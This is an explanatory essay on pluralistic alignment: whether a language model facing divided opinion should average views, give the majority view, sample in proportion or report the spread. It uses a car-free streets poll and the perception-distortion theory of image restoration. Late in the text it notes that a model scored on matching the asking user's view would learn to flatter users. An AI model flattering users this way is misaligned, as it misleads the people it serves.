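# Should an aligned AI model give a consensus answer or a sample from the range of human views?

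## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions on which people disagree. AI alignment is the effort to make such systems act according to human intentions and values. That goal does not determine what a model should say when those values conflict, so a developer has to decide whether an answer should blend the conflicting views, choose among them or set them all out. Engineers who restore damaged images face a similar choice. Several originals could have produced the same damaged photograph, and the estimate with the least expected error is a blurred combination of them.

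Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about expanding their city's car-free streets, a policy that *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses as an illustration. Of these people, 48 support the policy (scored +1), 10 are neutral (0) and 42 oppose it (−1). Someone who has said nothing about their own views then asks a language model whether the policy is a good idea. The model could give the average of the views, the most common view, one view chosen at random with a probability equal to the share of people who hold it, or a summary of how many people hold each view.

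The average is (48 − 42)/100 = +0.06, which is almost neutral. A reply at that point on the scale is a hedged answer, meaning one that takes a middle position or none, and only 10 of the 100 people hold the position it expresses. It also doesn't show how divided they are, because a town with 6 supporters and 94 neutral residents would have the same average.

The most common view, or mode, is support, and every user would hear it. But if four supporters changed sides, the count would be 44 in support and 46 opposed, and every user would hear the opposite view, although the average would have fallen only to −0.02.

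If the model picked a view at random, in proportion to how many people hold it, about 48 in every 100 users would get a reply in support, 42 a reply in opposition and 10 a neutral reply. Each would get a definite view that real people hold. Two users who compared replies might find them contradictory.

If the model reported the spread of views, every user would learn that just under half of those asked support the policy, about four in ten oppose it and the rest are neutral, perhaps along with the reasons on each side. This reply would be longer than the others and would not include a recommendation for users who wanted one.

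### How a language model arrives at a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the procedure. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate step, decoding, then selects a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Decoding can draw the token at random according to the probabilities. A developer can remove this source of chance by making decoding always take the most probable token, so that the same input yields the same output under fixed conditions.

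Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the rule, each probability p becomes p raised to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. In the simplest version of the example, the model replies with a single token, "support", "neutral" or "oppose", and its own probabilities happen to equal the shares in the poll. The rule then gives these chances:

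| Temperature | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | under 0.1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 2% | 42% |
| 1 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 2 | 42% | 19% | 39% |

At temperature 1, the replies match the poll. At 0.1, a six-point lead becomes a ratio of nearly four to one, and as the temperature approaches zero, every user gets the most common view. Changing the temperature therefore moves the model between two of the four outputs, a sample of views and the most common view. The other two, the average and the reported spread, are different texts, and the model must already assign them a high probability to produce them.

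In real replies, unlike in the table, temperature has no simple relation to the share of replies that take each side, because it acts on each token and a long reply may take a side in its first few words or only in its last sentence. The model's probabilities also may not match public opinion, because they come from its training, and the people who wrote the training text are not a representative sample of any electorate. Users cannot always change the temperature either. According to an error message reproduced in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one GPT-5 model rejects a temperature of 0.1 and accepts only the default of 1.

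Training has two broad phases. In the first, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The second, post-training, shapes the base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, completed it with George W. Bush's name and continued with stray facts about governors, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave Bush's name and dates in office, then stopped.

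Much of post-training relies on human raters, who compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any response. In the usual version, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score higher.

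Scores are an imperfect stand-in for quality, and a model that chases them too hard can drift into odd text, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty. The letters stand for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and training maximises

expected reward − β × (divergence from a reference model),

where the reference is normally the model as it stood before this stage. A larger weight β pulls the model harder towards its starting point. Post-training can also bring on mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers where many would be acceptable.

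### Three meanings of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its standard vocabulary for models that serve people with differing values. It defines three properties a model might have.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question, which it can do in a single response. Such a model would therefore report the spread of views, though it could describe support and opposition without giving the figures of 48 and 42. Whether it must also include the neutral position depends on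 whether 10 people in 100 count as a significant swath, and someone has to choose that threshold. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can produce false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same room as a common one, and they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

A model has distributional pluralism if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen group of people, the reference population. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, give the example that if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model generates that opinion 70% of the time. Each reply is thus a random draw from the population's views, in proportion to how common they are. Distributional pluralism is a property of many replies together, so nobody can check it from one conversation. A model with this property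 also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer first removes the unreasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues admit that it is unclear who the reference population should be for a general-purpose chatbot.

The choice of population matters even when a model's totals are right. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still reproduces the overall 50/50 split but badly misrepresents both groups. A figure such as 48/10/42 therefore describes one particular set of people, and a proportional model fitted to it may be wrong about every neighbourhood in the city.

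In steerable pluralism, a model is given a question and a perspective, and its response must be consistent with that perspective or follow from it. For example, a user might ask about car-free streets and add that access for people with limited mobility should come first, and the model would reason from that priority. Ziems and colleagues count personalisation, which fits a model to one user's values, as a form of steering and warn that it may put people in echo chambers.

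Steering requires none of the four outputs, because the user has already said which perspective they want and the model doesn't need to average the 100 people, count them or draw from them. The model has to choose among the four when the user gives no perspective, as when someone types only the question. It may face a smaller version of the same choice when the user names a group instead of a view. A request for the opinion of local shopkeepers, for example, doesn't settle what the model should do if the shopkeepers are split, and Sorensen and colleagues note that a model conditioned on a population may still face disagreement within it.

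None of the definitions requires the average or the most common view. But Sorensen and colleagues observe that training on human preferences implicitly assumes a model should fit the average preference, which makes differences between people look like noise. Some of this variation is noise, and how much depends on why people's answers differ.

### Why people's answers differ

The same 48/10/42 split could arise because people hold different values, because the evidence on a factual question is incomplete, or because some of them answered carelessly.

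Some disagreements are about values. Two residents may agree on how car-free streets would affect traffic, trade and air quality, and still disagree about whether to have them because one cares more about quiet and the other about access. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that facts cannot settle such a dispute, because the residents disagree partly about which facts matter and how. Drawing on the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls, it concludes that real conflicts of value should stay visible in public deliberation. The average does badly by that standard, because a reader of a near-neutral reply cannot tell that there was a conflict. A random draw does only a little better, because the conflict is visible only to someone who sees many replies, and each user sees one.

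Now suppose that the pollster had asked whether closing the streets would reduce road accidents. The answers might split in the same way, but this question has a true answer, and a good enough study would move people towards it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the situation as an equation for the label that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t*:

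label = μ(*j*) + β(*j*) + ρ(*i*) + σ(*i*, *j*, *t*).

Here μ is the truth about the item, β is the error caused by the item's own difficulty, ρ is the person's stable tendency to err, and σ is a momentary lapse. In one of their illustrations, an annotator with medical knowledge twice labels a claim about vitamin D correctly while another annotator twice gets it wrong, a difference due to ρ. Someone who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next has had a lapse (σ). Pooling many people's answers tends to cancel the lapses, and also the personal tendencies if they do not all lean the same way. It does not reduce β, because an ambiguous or difficult item misleads everyone in the same way.

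On questions of value, Chew and colleagues allow each person to have their own true answer. A stable difference between two people is then part of what the survey is meant to measure, whereas it would count as error if there were only one true answer. They offer a statistical test of whether a single truth or individual truths better describe a set of labels, because the result affects whether to aggregate the labels, personalise or model the whole distribution.

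It is hard to separate carelessness from other causes of disagreement among raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections of human judgments on pairs of model responses and found that raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. More than 75% involved vague prompts or differing tastes in length, format or complexity. Errors in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of cases in one collection and 24% in the other. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take these results as evidence that datasets erase legitimate differences when they reduce several judgments to one consensus label.

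But a single judgment from each rater cannot show whether that rater would give it again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined people who had rated the same text more than once. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical text differed by at least 15 points, the paper attributed 57% to non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but must enter something, and another 32% to preferences that raters made up on the spot, depending on what seemed salient. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not overturn the finding that much disagreement is real. But "careless" is too narrow a word for inconsistent raters, since inconsistency persisted among those who had passed attention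 checks.

This noise may not cancel out. In one dataset of judgments about harmful prompts, less consistent raters were also more permissive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. In the street example, if the 10 neutral residents actually had no opinion, dropping them would leave 48 supporters and 42 opponents, or 53% to 47%. Of the four outputs, only the most common view would stay the same.

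The right output may well depend on why people disagree. If some answers are careless, a model that reproduced them in proportion would be copying mistakes. When the evidence is incomplete, a better reply says what the evidence supports and how strongly; a random draw would tell some users that the streets will become safer and others that they will not, when only one of these can be true. The case for reporting the spread of views, or sampling from them in proportion, is strongest when people's values conflict. Even then, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy for a model, need people to converge on one result. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it.

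## Why the least-error estimate blurs and a realistic sample errs

Suppose the number plate in a photo of a distant car is blurred, and one character could be a 3 or an 8. Restoring the sharp character is an inverse problem, which means recovering an unknown original from incomplete or noisy data that several originals could have produced. No calculation can fully undo the blur, because a 3 and an 8 can look almost the same once blurred.

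Restoration software therefore calculates the probability of each possible original by combining how common it is with how likely it is to produce this smudge. These probabilities, given the smudge, are called the posterior distribution. If they are 60% for the 8 and 40% for the 3, the software still has to return a single picture.

It could return the posterior mean, the average of the possible originals weighted by their probabilities. The left side of an 8 has strokes that a 3 lacks, so those pixels are 60% black in the mean, and the picture shows a half-faded character that doesn't appear on any number plate. It could return the mode, the single most probable original, which is a crisp 8. Or it could return a posterior sample, one original drawn at random according to its posterior probability. The sample would be a crisp 8 60% of the time and a crisp 3 40% of the time.

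Engineers often score a restoration by the average squared difference between its pixels and the true ones. The grey smear scores best on this measure. If black is 1 and white is 0, a guess of 1 for one of the doubtful pixels is right 60% of the time and off by 1 otherwise, so its expected squared error is 0.4. A guess of 0.6 is never right, but its expected squared error is only 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Squaring penalizes large errors so heavily that always being off by a little scores better than occasionally being off by a lot. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error in every inverse problem for the same reason.

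### A truth with three possible values

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, work through a case small enough to calculate by hand. The truth is −1, 0 or +1. The two outer values have the same probability, p₁, and 0 has probability p₀. An observer sees y, which is the truth plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to estimate the truth. The posterior probability of each value n is proportional to

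p(n) × exp(−(y − n)²/2).

Suppose p₁ is 0.4, p₀ is 0.2 and the observer sees y = 0.3. The formula then gives probabilities of 25% for −1, 28% for 0 and 46% for +1. The posterior mean is 0.21, a value the truth cannot take. As y varies, the mean takes every value strictly between −1 and +1, and 0 is the only one of these the truth can take.

The mode is always a possible truth, but with these probabilities it is never 0, although the truth is 0 one time in five. Someone who saw only the estimates would conclude that 0 never occurred. The mode is +1 for every positive observation and −1 for every negative one. Even an observation of exactly 0 leaves −1 and +1 at 35% each and 0 at 29%. Blau and Michaeli show that the mode is never 0 whenever the natural logarithm of p₁/p₀ exceeds 1/2, which means p₀ is below about 23%.

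A posterior sample avoids both faults. Over many observations, it returns −1, 0 and +1 exactly as often as each is the true value. But it can be badly wrong in a single case. When the observer sees 0.3, the sample is −1 a quarter of the time, even though +1 is nearly twice as probable.

The same faults appear in pictures. Blau and Michaeli assembled each image from 100 small tiles drawn at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blank tiles. They added noise at three strengths, then restored the images. The posterior mean produced blurry digits, although every original was pure black and white. The mode produced sharp tiles, but more of them were blank as the noise increased.

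Blank tiles make up only one eleventh of the collection, but they are all identical. Before any data come in, the blank tile has a probability of 1 in 11, while each digit image has a probability of 1 in 59,400. When heavy noise makes the digit images hard to tell apart, the blank tile is the most probable single image, even though ten originals in eleven are digits. The mode thus depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If all the digit images were grouped under the single label "digit", that label would start with a probability of 10 in 11.

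### The perception-distortion theorem

Blau and Michaeli proved that a better error measure cannot remove the conflict between making a picture accurate and making it look good. Engineers had noticed for years that the most accurate algorithms often produced the worst-looking pictures, but they commonly blamed the error measures and kept searching for better ones.

Their theorem relates two quantities. Distortion is the expected error between a restored image and its original, under whatever measure of error one likes. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images, taken as a group, resemble real ones, whether or not each is the right one. It corresponds to a test in which an observer sees one picture, equally likely to be real or restored, and has to tell which it is. The best possible observer succeeds with probability

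½ + ½ × d,

where d is the total variation distance between the distribution of restored images and the distribution of real ones. This distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. At d = 0 the observer might as well toss a coin.

The perception-distortion function P(D) is the smallest distance from real images that any method can reach if its expected error is at most D:

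P(D) = minimum of d(real, restored), subject to expected error ≤ D.

By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D grows, for any measure of error. It is also convex if the distance between distributions is convex in its second argument, as total variation and most other common distances are.

The proof of the first part is short. A looser limit on error admits every method that met the tighter limit, and perhaps others, so the best attainable realism cannot get worse. For convexity, a biased coin can decide, for each image, whether to use the best method under a limit D₁ or the best under a limit D₂. The mixture's expected error is at most the weighted average of D₁ and D₂. Because the distance is convex, the mixture's distance from real images is also at most the weighted average of the two methods' distances. The best method under the averaged limit must do at least as well as the mixture, so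 the curve cannot rise above a straight line between two of its points.

Because the tradeoff between error and realism is convex, it is most severe at the two ends. A method with close to the minimum error must give up a lot of realism to reduce its error slightly, and an almost perfectly realistic method must accept a large increase in error to become slightly more realistic.

A curve that never rises could still be flat, in which case there would be no tradeoff. It is flat if the method with the least error is also realistic, but no error measure can guarantee that. For a given observation, a method that minimises expected error can randomise only among outputs that tie for the lowest expected error. Without ties, it returns one fixed output for each observation, and Blau and Michaeli prove that its outputs then cannot keep matching the distribution of real images when the mix of images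 and observations changes slightly. With ties, at least one of the equally good methods is unrealistic. The least-error method can still be realistic in a particular setting. In the three-value example, the mode has the right distribution if p₀ is zero, because only −1 and +1 are then possible.

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small image, here fourfold. They plotted an automatic score for realism against each of six error measures, some of them designed to reflect human judgement. In every plot, no algorithm had both low error and high realism. Among those that came closest to having both, the more realistic ones had larger errors. This could merely reflect the algorithms of the time, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the proof. But it suggests that the conflict between low error and realism matters in practice and is milder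 for error measures that capture what a picture depicts.

The mode is a poor compromise between accuracy and realism. In the digit experiment, Blau and Michaeli trained denoisers to minimise squared error plus a penalty for unrealistic output. As they raised the penalty's weight, the restorations went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. One of these denoisers had the same squared error as the mode and was far more realistic.

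### Why a sample has twice the least error

For squared error, the price of realism has an exact upper limit. Fix an observation y. Let x be the unknown original, m the posterior mean and s a posterior sample. The sample's error splits into two parts:

x − s = (x − m) − (s − m).

Squaring both sides and taking expectations gives

E‖x − s‖² = E‖x − m‖² + E‖s − m‖² − 2E[(x − m)·(s − m)].

The first term on the right is the error of the posterior mean, which is the least possible error, D_min. The second term has the same value because, given y, the sample follows the same distribution as the original and so varies around m by the same amount. The software draws s using only y and fresh randomness, so s and x are independent given y. Both average to m, so the positive and negative products in the last term cancel, making it zero. The total is 2 × D_min, and averaging over all possible observations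 leaves the factor of 2 unchanged.

Blau and Michaeli reach this result by slightly different algebra, and it holds for every distribution of originals and every kind of damage. The posterior mean has error because the truth varies around it, and a sample adds an equal amount of variation of its own.

The same steps work for any other estimate e that depends only on the data:

E‖x − e‖² = D_min + E‖e − m‖².

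Every estimate therefore has the minimum error plus its own expected squared distance from the posterior mean.

Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, because sampling from the posterior achieves it with exactly twice the minimum. If the software draws from the posterior for each photograph it receives, then over many photographs it returns each possible original as often as that original really occurs. Even the best observer can then do no better than chance at telling its outputs from real originals. Some other perfectly realistic method may be more accurate. In the comparison of 16 algorithms, those with the best realism scores had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times the lowest, so their squared error was nearly double.

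*PRISM* (Fallah and Yang, 2026) derives the factor for a new kind of model, the Schrödinger bridge, which restores an image by moving in small random steps from the damaged version to a clean one. In a simplified setting where all quantities follow bell curves, the posterior mean has error P and the model's output has error P + V₀, where V₀ is the variance that the random steps produce. With any finite number of steps, V₀ is smaller than P, so the error stays below 2P, but only because the model's outputs vary too little.

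Fallah and Yang also trained bridge models on small photographs of faces. The most accurate version was the least realistic of those they compared. Its accuracy was 25.75 decibels, against 25.01 for the standard version, but its distance from real faces on a common index was 14.14, against 7.87.

### The error figures for the street poll

In the poll on car-free streets, support is scored +1, neutral 0 and opposition −1. Here the unknown original is the view of one resident chosen at random. The model has no data about that resident, so the posterior distribution is the poll's 48/10/42 split.

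The posterior mean is 0.06, a position that nobody holds. Its expected squared error is

0.48 × 0.94² + 0.10 × 0.06² + 0.42 × 1.06² = 0.896.

A posterior sample has twice that error, or 1.793. The mode, +1, is off by 1 for the neutral residents and by 2 for the opponents, so its error is 0.10 × 1 + 0.42 × 4 = 1.78.

Accuracy can also be measured by how often the answer exactly matches the resident's own view. The mode matches 48% of the time. A sample matches with probability 0.48² + 0.10² + 0.42², or 41.7%, which is the chance that the model draws the same view the resident holds. The last column of the table shows the results of Blau and Michaeli's test, in which an observer who knows the poll figures sees one answer, equally likely to come from a resident or from the model, and guesses which.

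| Answer | Expected squared error | Matches a random resident | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (0.06) | 0.896 | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral (0) | 0.900 | 10% | 95% |
| Most common view (+1) | 1.780 | 48% | 76% |
| Random view, in proportion | 1.793 | 41.7% | 50% |

The average and the neutral answer have about half the error of the mode and the sample, but they match few residents or none. The sample has slightly more squared error than the mode and clearly fewer matches. When the model knows nothing about the person, a random draw can't be expected to match more often than the most common view, because any other view is less likely to match. The only reason to sample is in the last column, which describes the replies as a whole rather than how close each one is to its recipient's view.

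The near-tie in squared error comes from the even split. In a town with 80 supporters and 20 opponents, the mode would have an error of 0.80 and a sample would have 1.28. With 40 supporters, 30 neutral people and 30 opponents, the sample would have the smaller error, 1.38 against the mode's 1.50.

### When realism costs less than double

Posterior sampling is often a wasteful way to be realistic. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact shape of the curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance measures realism. That distance depends on how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If D\* is the least possible error and P\* is the distance between the distribution of posterior means and that of real images, then the least error at a permitted distance P is

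D(P) = D\* + (P\* − P)², for P between 0 and P\*.

Perfect realism, at P = 0, therefore requires an error of D\* + P\*², which is at most 2D\* and often less. The best perfectly realistic method computes the posterior mean and then converts it into a realistic image, using the conversion that changes the means as little as possible overall.

A bell-curve example shows how much smaller the error can be than with posterior sampling. Suppose the truth and the noise each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Given an observation y, the posterior mean is y/2, with an error of 0.5, while a posterior sample has an error of 1. Across observations, the posterior means have a variance of only 0.5, compared with 1 for the truth. Multiplying each mean by √2 corrects this. The new estimate, y/√2, has exactly the same distribution as the truth, and its error is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. That is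 about 17% above the least possible error, compared with 100% for a posterior sample, and the method needs no randomness.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, turned the idea into a working system. One network predicts the posterior mean, and a second moves the result step by step towards a realistic image. They prove that, under mild conditions, the error of an ideal version cannot exceed that of a posterior sampler. In a standard face-restoration test against ten other systems, theirs scored best on two of four realism measures and two of five error measures, and second or third on the rest. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) takes the formula of Freirich and colleagues as its starting point.

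Freirich and colleagues also prove that a weighted average of the posterior mean and the best perfectly realistic image is optimal at every point between those two extremes. Because the formula is quadratic, going halfway from the mean to perfect realism adds only a quarter of the error that going all the way would add. In the street poll, going halfway would mean averaging each sampled view with 0.06. The replies would sit at 0.53, 0.03 and −0.47, and the expected squared error would be 1.12. Under the Wasserstein distance, these replies would count as partly realistic because they are closer to real views than the mean is. But no resident holds any of these positions, so the observer in the table would recognise every one of them as the model's.

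A perfectly realistic method can have a lower error than posterior sampling only when it has partial information. Freirich and colleagues show that posterior sampling is the best perfectly realistic method when each component of the image is either fully recoverable from the data or not recoverable at all. They consider this unlikely for most photographs, but it is true of the poll. The model has no information about the resident, so it can't match realistic answers to the people they fit. The posterior mean is 0.06 for everyone and P\*² equals D\* at 0.896, so the error of the best perfectly realistic method is exactly twice the minimum. Getting below that factor of two would require some information about the person asking.

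A realistic method that is more accurate than the posterior sampler may return a convincing picture that could not have produced the data. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) proves that when the damage involves no chance, such as shrinking an image by a fixed rule, only the posterior sampler is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. A method is perfectly consistent if shrinking the restored image again gives back the small image one started with.

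### Realistic detail that was never there

The bell-curve estimate y/√2 is realistic only across many observations. For any single observation it returns one fixed value, while the truth could be any of a range of values. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, judging realism separately for each damaged image. To be perfectly realistic, the restorations of one blurred photograph must follow the posterior distribution for that photograph. Only posterior sampling does this, so under this standard no perfectly realistic method can have a lower error than posterior sampling.

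Cohen and colleagues also replace squared error with entropy power, a measure of how unpredictable a quantity is. It is the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original given the data, which reflects how much information the damage destroyed. For any method, the entropy power of the error is at least

η × inherent uncertainty,

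where η rises from 1 to 2 as realism approaches perfection. Perfect realism thus at least doubles the inherent uncertainty, and for bell-curve distributions it exactly doubles it. The reason resembles the one for squared error. The error of a posterior sample is the difference between two independent quantities, the original and the sample, which are equally unpredictable.

Cohen and colleagues tie this extra uncertainty to hallucinations, realistic-looking details that the original did not contain. They tested models that enlarge images and models that fill in missing regions, and none combined high realism with low uncertainty. In their sample pictures, the more realistic outputs contained more invented detail. This link is less firmly established than the theorem. Entropy is very hard to estimate for images, so they measured an upper bound on uncertainty, and they did not count false details.

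*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without assigning probabilities to the originals. It considers all the realistic originals that could have produced the data. If a method returns only realistic images that fit the data, it cannot invent a detail larger than the largest difference between two of these originals. But if it also returns nearly the same image each time, it will add small false details to some images, however good its design. In the number plate example, both a 3 and an 8 fit the smudge, so a method that always returns a crisp 8 will add false strokes whenever the plate had a 3.

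These errors matter most when someone acts on the picture. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of software that speeds up MRI scans by reconstructing missing data. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated scans contained new artefacts. In two patients the artefacts could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion. Viewers can see where information is missing from the blur in a posterior mean but not from a single sharp sample, so some researchers return several different restorations.

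### Imitating a sampler without randomness

Developers often want software that returns the same output for the same input. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) found that if such a deterministic method is also trained to look like a posterior sampler, tiny changes to its input must produce large changes in its output.

In the number plate example, a posterior sampler given many nearly identical smudges returns an 8 for about 60% of them and a 3 for about 40%. A method without randomness can match these shares only by reading some smudges as 8 and others as 3. Since the smudges barely differ, a slight change to a few pixels can switch its output from one character to the other.

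The theorem states this in terms of the Lipschitz constant K, the largest ratio between a change in a method's output and the change in its input that caused it. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of pairs: restored images with their damaged inputs, and real originals with theirs. W would be zero for a posterior sampler. For any deterministic method in a problem where the data do not determine the original,

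K ≥ m₁/√W − m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are constants that depend on the problem. As W approaches zero, K grows without limit.

Ohayon and colleagues checked the prediction on existing super-resolution algorithms by altering each input pixel by at most one grey level, a change too small to see. The algorithms that came closer to posterior sampling changed their outputs more, apart from a few that did poorly on both counts. In another experiment, they made barely visible changes to 1,000 small, noisy pictures of faces to try to make an automatic classifier label the restored faces as female. With GFPGAN, a deterministic system that produces realistic faces, the share of restorations classified as female rose from 63.3% to 72.2%. The attack failed on a network they had trained only to minimise pixel error, which produces blurrier restorations. Its share fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

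The instability is also useful. Ohayon and colleagues repeatedly made small changes to GFPGAN's input and obtained a series of different, plausible faces from almost the same blurred picture. Changes that a viewer would hardly notice produced the variety that a sampler gets from random draws.

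## What carries over from images to opinions

The character on the blurred number plate was either a 3 or an 8, and anyone who finds the car can check which. The poll on car-free streets has no original answer to recover, so its error figures were calculated using one randomly chosen resident's view as the target. Some other targets would change which answer is best.

### What counts as an error

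In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) analyse methods for turning many judgments into one. Before they ask whether a method finds the truth, they assume that every question has "an independent fact of the matter". The assumption holds for the number plate but may fail for a conflict of values. Even if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers think, 48% support doesn't give a policy a 48% chance of being right. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) gives the example of a population whose strong support for a discriminatory policy would not make it just.

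Without a true answer, one can still measure how far a reply lies from people's views. Dietrich and List describe a family of rules that choose the value with the smallest total distance from everyone's judgments. If distance is the squared gap between two values, the rule returns the average. If it is the plain size of the gap, the rule returns the median, the middle view when everyone stands in order. And if every mismatch counts as 1, however large, the best answer is the mode. Lining up the 100 residents from opposition to support puts the neutral ones in places 43 to 52, so the median view is neutral. The three measures therefore favour three different answers to the same poll:

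| Measure of error | Best single answer | Its expected error | Error of a random view | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap | Average (0.06) | 0.896 | 1.793 | 100% |
| Size of gap | Neutral | 0.900 | 0.986 | 10% |
| Any mismatch | Support | 0.520 | 0.583 | 12% |

A posterior sample thus doubles the error only when error is measured by squared gaps. Under the other two measures, a random view's error is only about a tenth higher than the best answer's.

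Squared gaps make sense for pixels because brightness is a number, but the score of −1 for opposition is only a pollster's convention. Suppose the pollster had scored opposition as −2, reasoning that opponents feel more strongly. The average would fall from +0.06 to −0.36, while the median would still be neutral and the mode would still be support. Dietrich and List point out that when the spacing of a scale is arbitrary, an average has no meaning independent of that scale. A median only requires the options to have an order. When they have none, as with candidates for an office, there is no average or median, but we can still find the most common choice or draw one person's choice at random.

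One could instead measure error against the view of the user who asks. If the model knows nothing about that user, and users resemble residents, the figures stay the same. If the user mentions owning a shop on one of the streets, the model can make a better guess and the expected error falls. But a reply with no error would simply repeat the user's opinion. The owner of a damaged photograph wants the original back, but someone who asks whether a policy is a good idea usually wants something they don't already have. A model that improved on this measure would get better at flattering users. The measure suits requests in which the reply should express the user's view, such as a letter to the council in the user's name.

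### Three substitutes for an average text

Software can average two photographs pixel by pixel, but it can't average two essays that way. A model that aims for a middle view therefore has to produce something other than a literal average.

The model could take a midpoint stance, such as "Car-free streets would be very slightly better than the present arrangement," but most of the residents would reject that definite claim. Or it could write something vague, such as "There are many considerations, and much depends on local circumstances." Almost everyone could accept that sentence because it takes no position. Like a blurred picture, vague text keeps only what the possible originals have in common. But a viewer can see where a blurred picture is missing detail, while a reader of the vague sentence can't tell whether the residents are divided, indifferent or short of evidence.

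The other substitute is a real response that lies close to all the others. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, finds one. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, define it as choosing the output with the lowest expected error among several candidates, instead of the output with the highest probability. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, set out the usual procedure:

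1. The model generates a number of responses to the same prompt by random sampling.
2. A program scores how similar each response is to every other, for instance by shared words or by a neural network's estimate of shared meaning.
3. The program averages each response's scores.
4. It returns the response with the highest average.

With 100 responses, step 2 takes up to 10,000 comparisons, so MBR costs far more than a single reply.

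Suppose the model samples 100 replies about the streets, and 48 support, 10 are neutral and 42 oppose. If similarity falls with the squared gap between stances, MBR returns a neutral reply, even though only 10 samples were neutral, because it has the smallest average squared gap from the rest. If similarity is 1 for the same stance and 0 otherwise, MBR returns support. Faria and Smith (2025) note in *Sample, Don't Search* that MBR with an exact-match score is majority voting. Whether MBR behaves like an average or a mode therefore depends on the similarity score.

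Either way, the result is a response the model produced. According to *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026), MBR on ordinary text can do no better than the best response in the sample, because two texts can't be combined the way two sets can be intersected. When researchers converted the responses into structured forms that a program can combine, such as sets of separate answers, the combined result outperformed MBR on the raw text. In the street example, a sample of ten replies would contain no neutral one about 35% of the time, and MBR would then return a reply that takes a side.

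A real response can still be a poor compromise. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt tells the model to write either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Among six candidates, standard MBR chose the one that broke this instruction by offering a few steps and a line for an email, because it had something in common with every other candidate.

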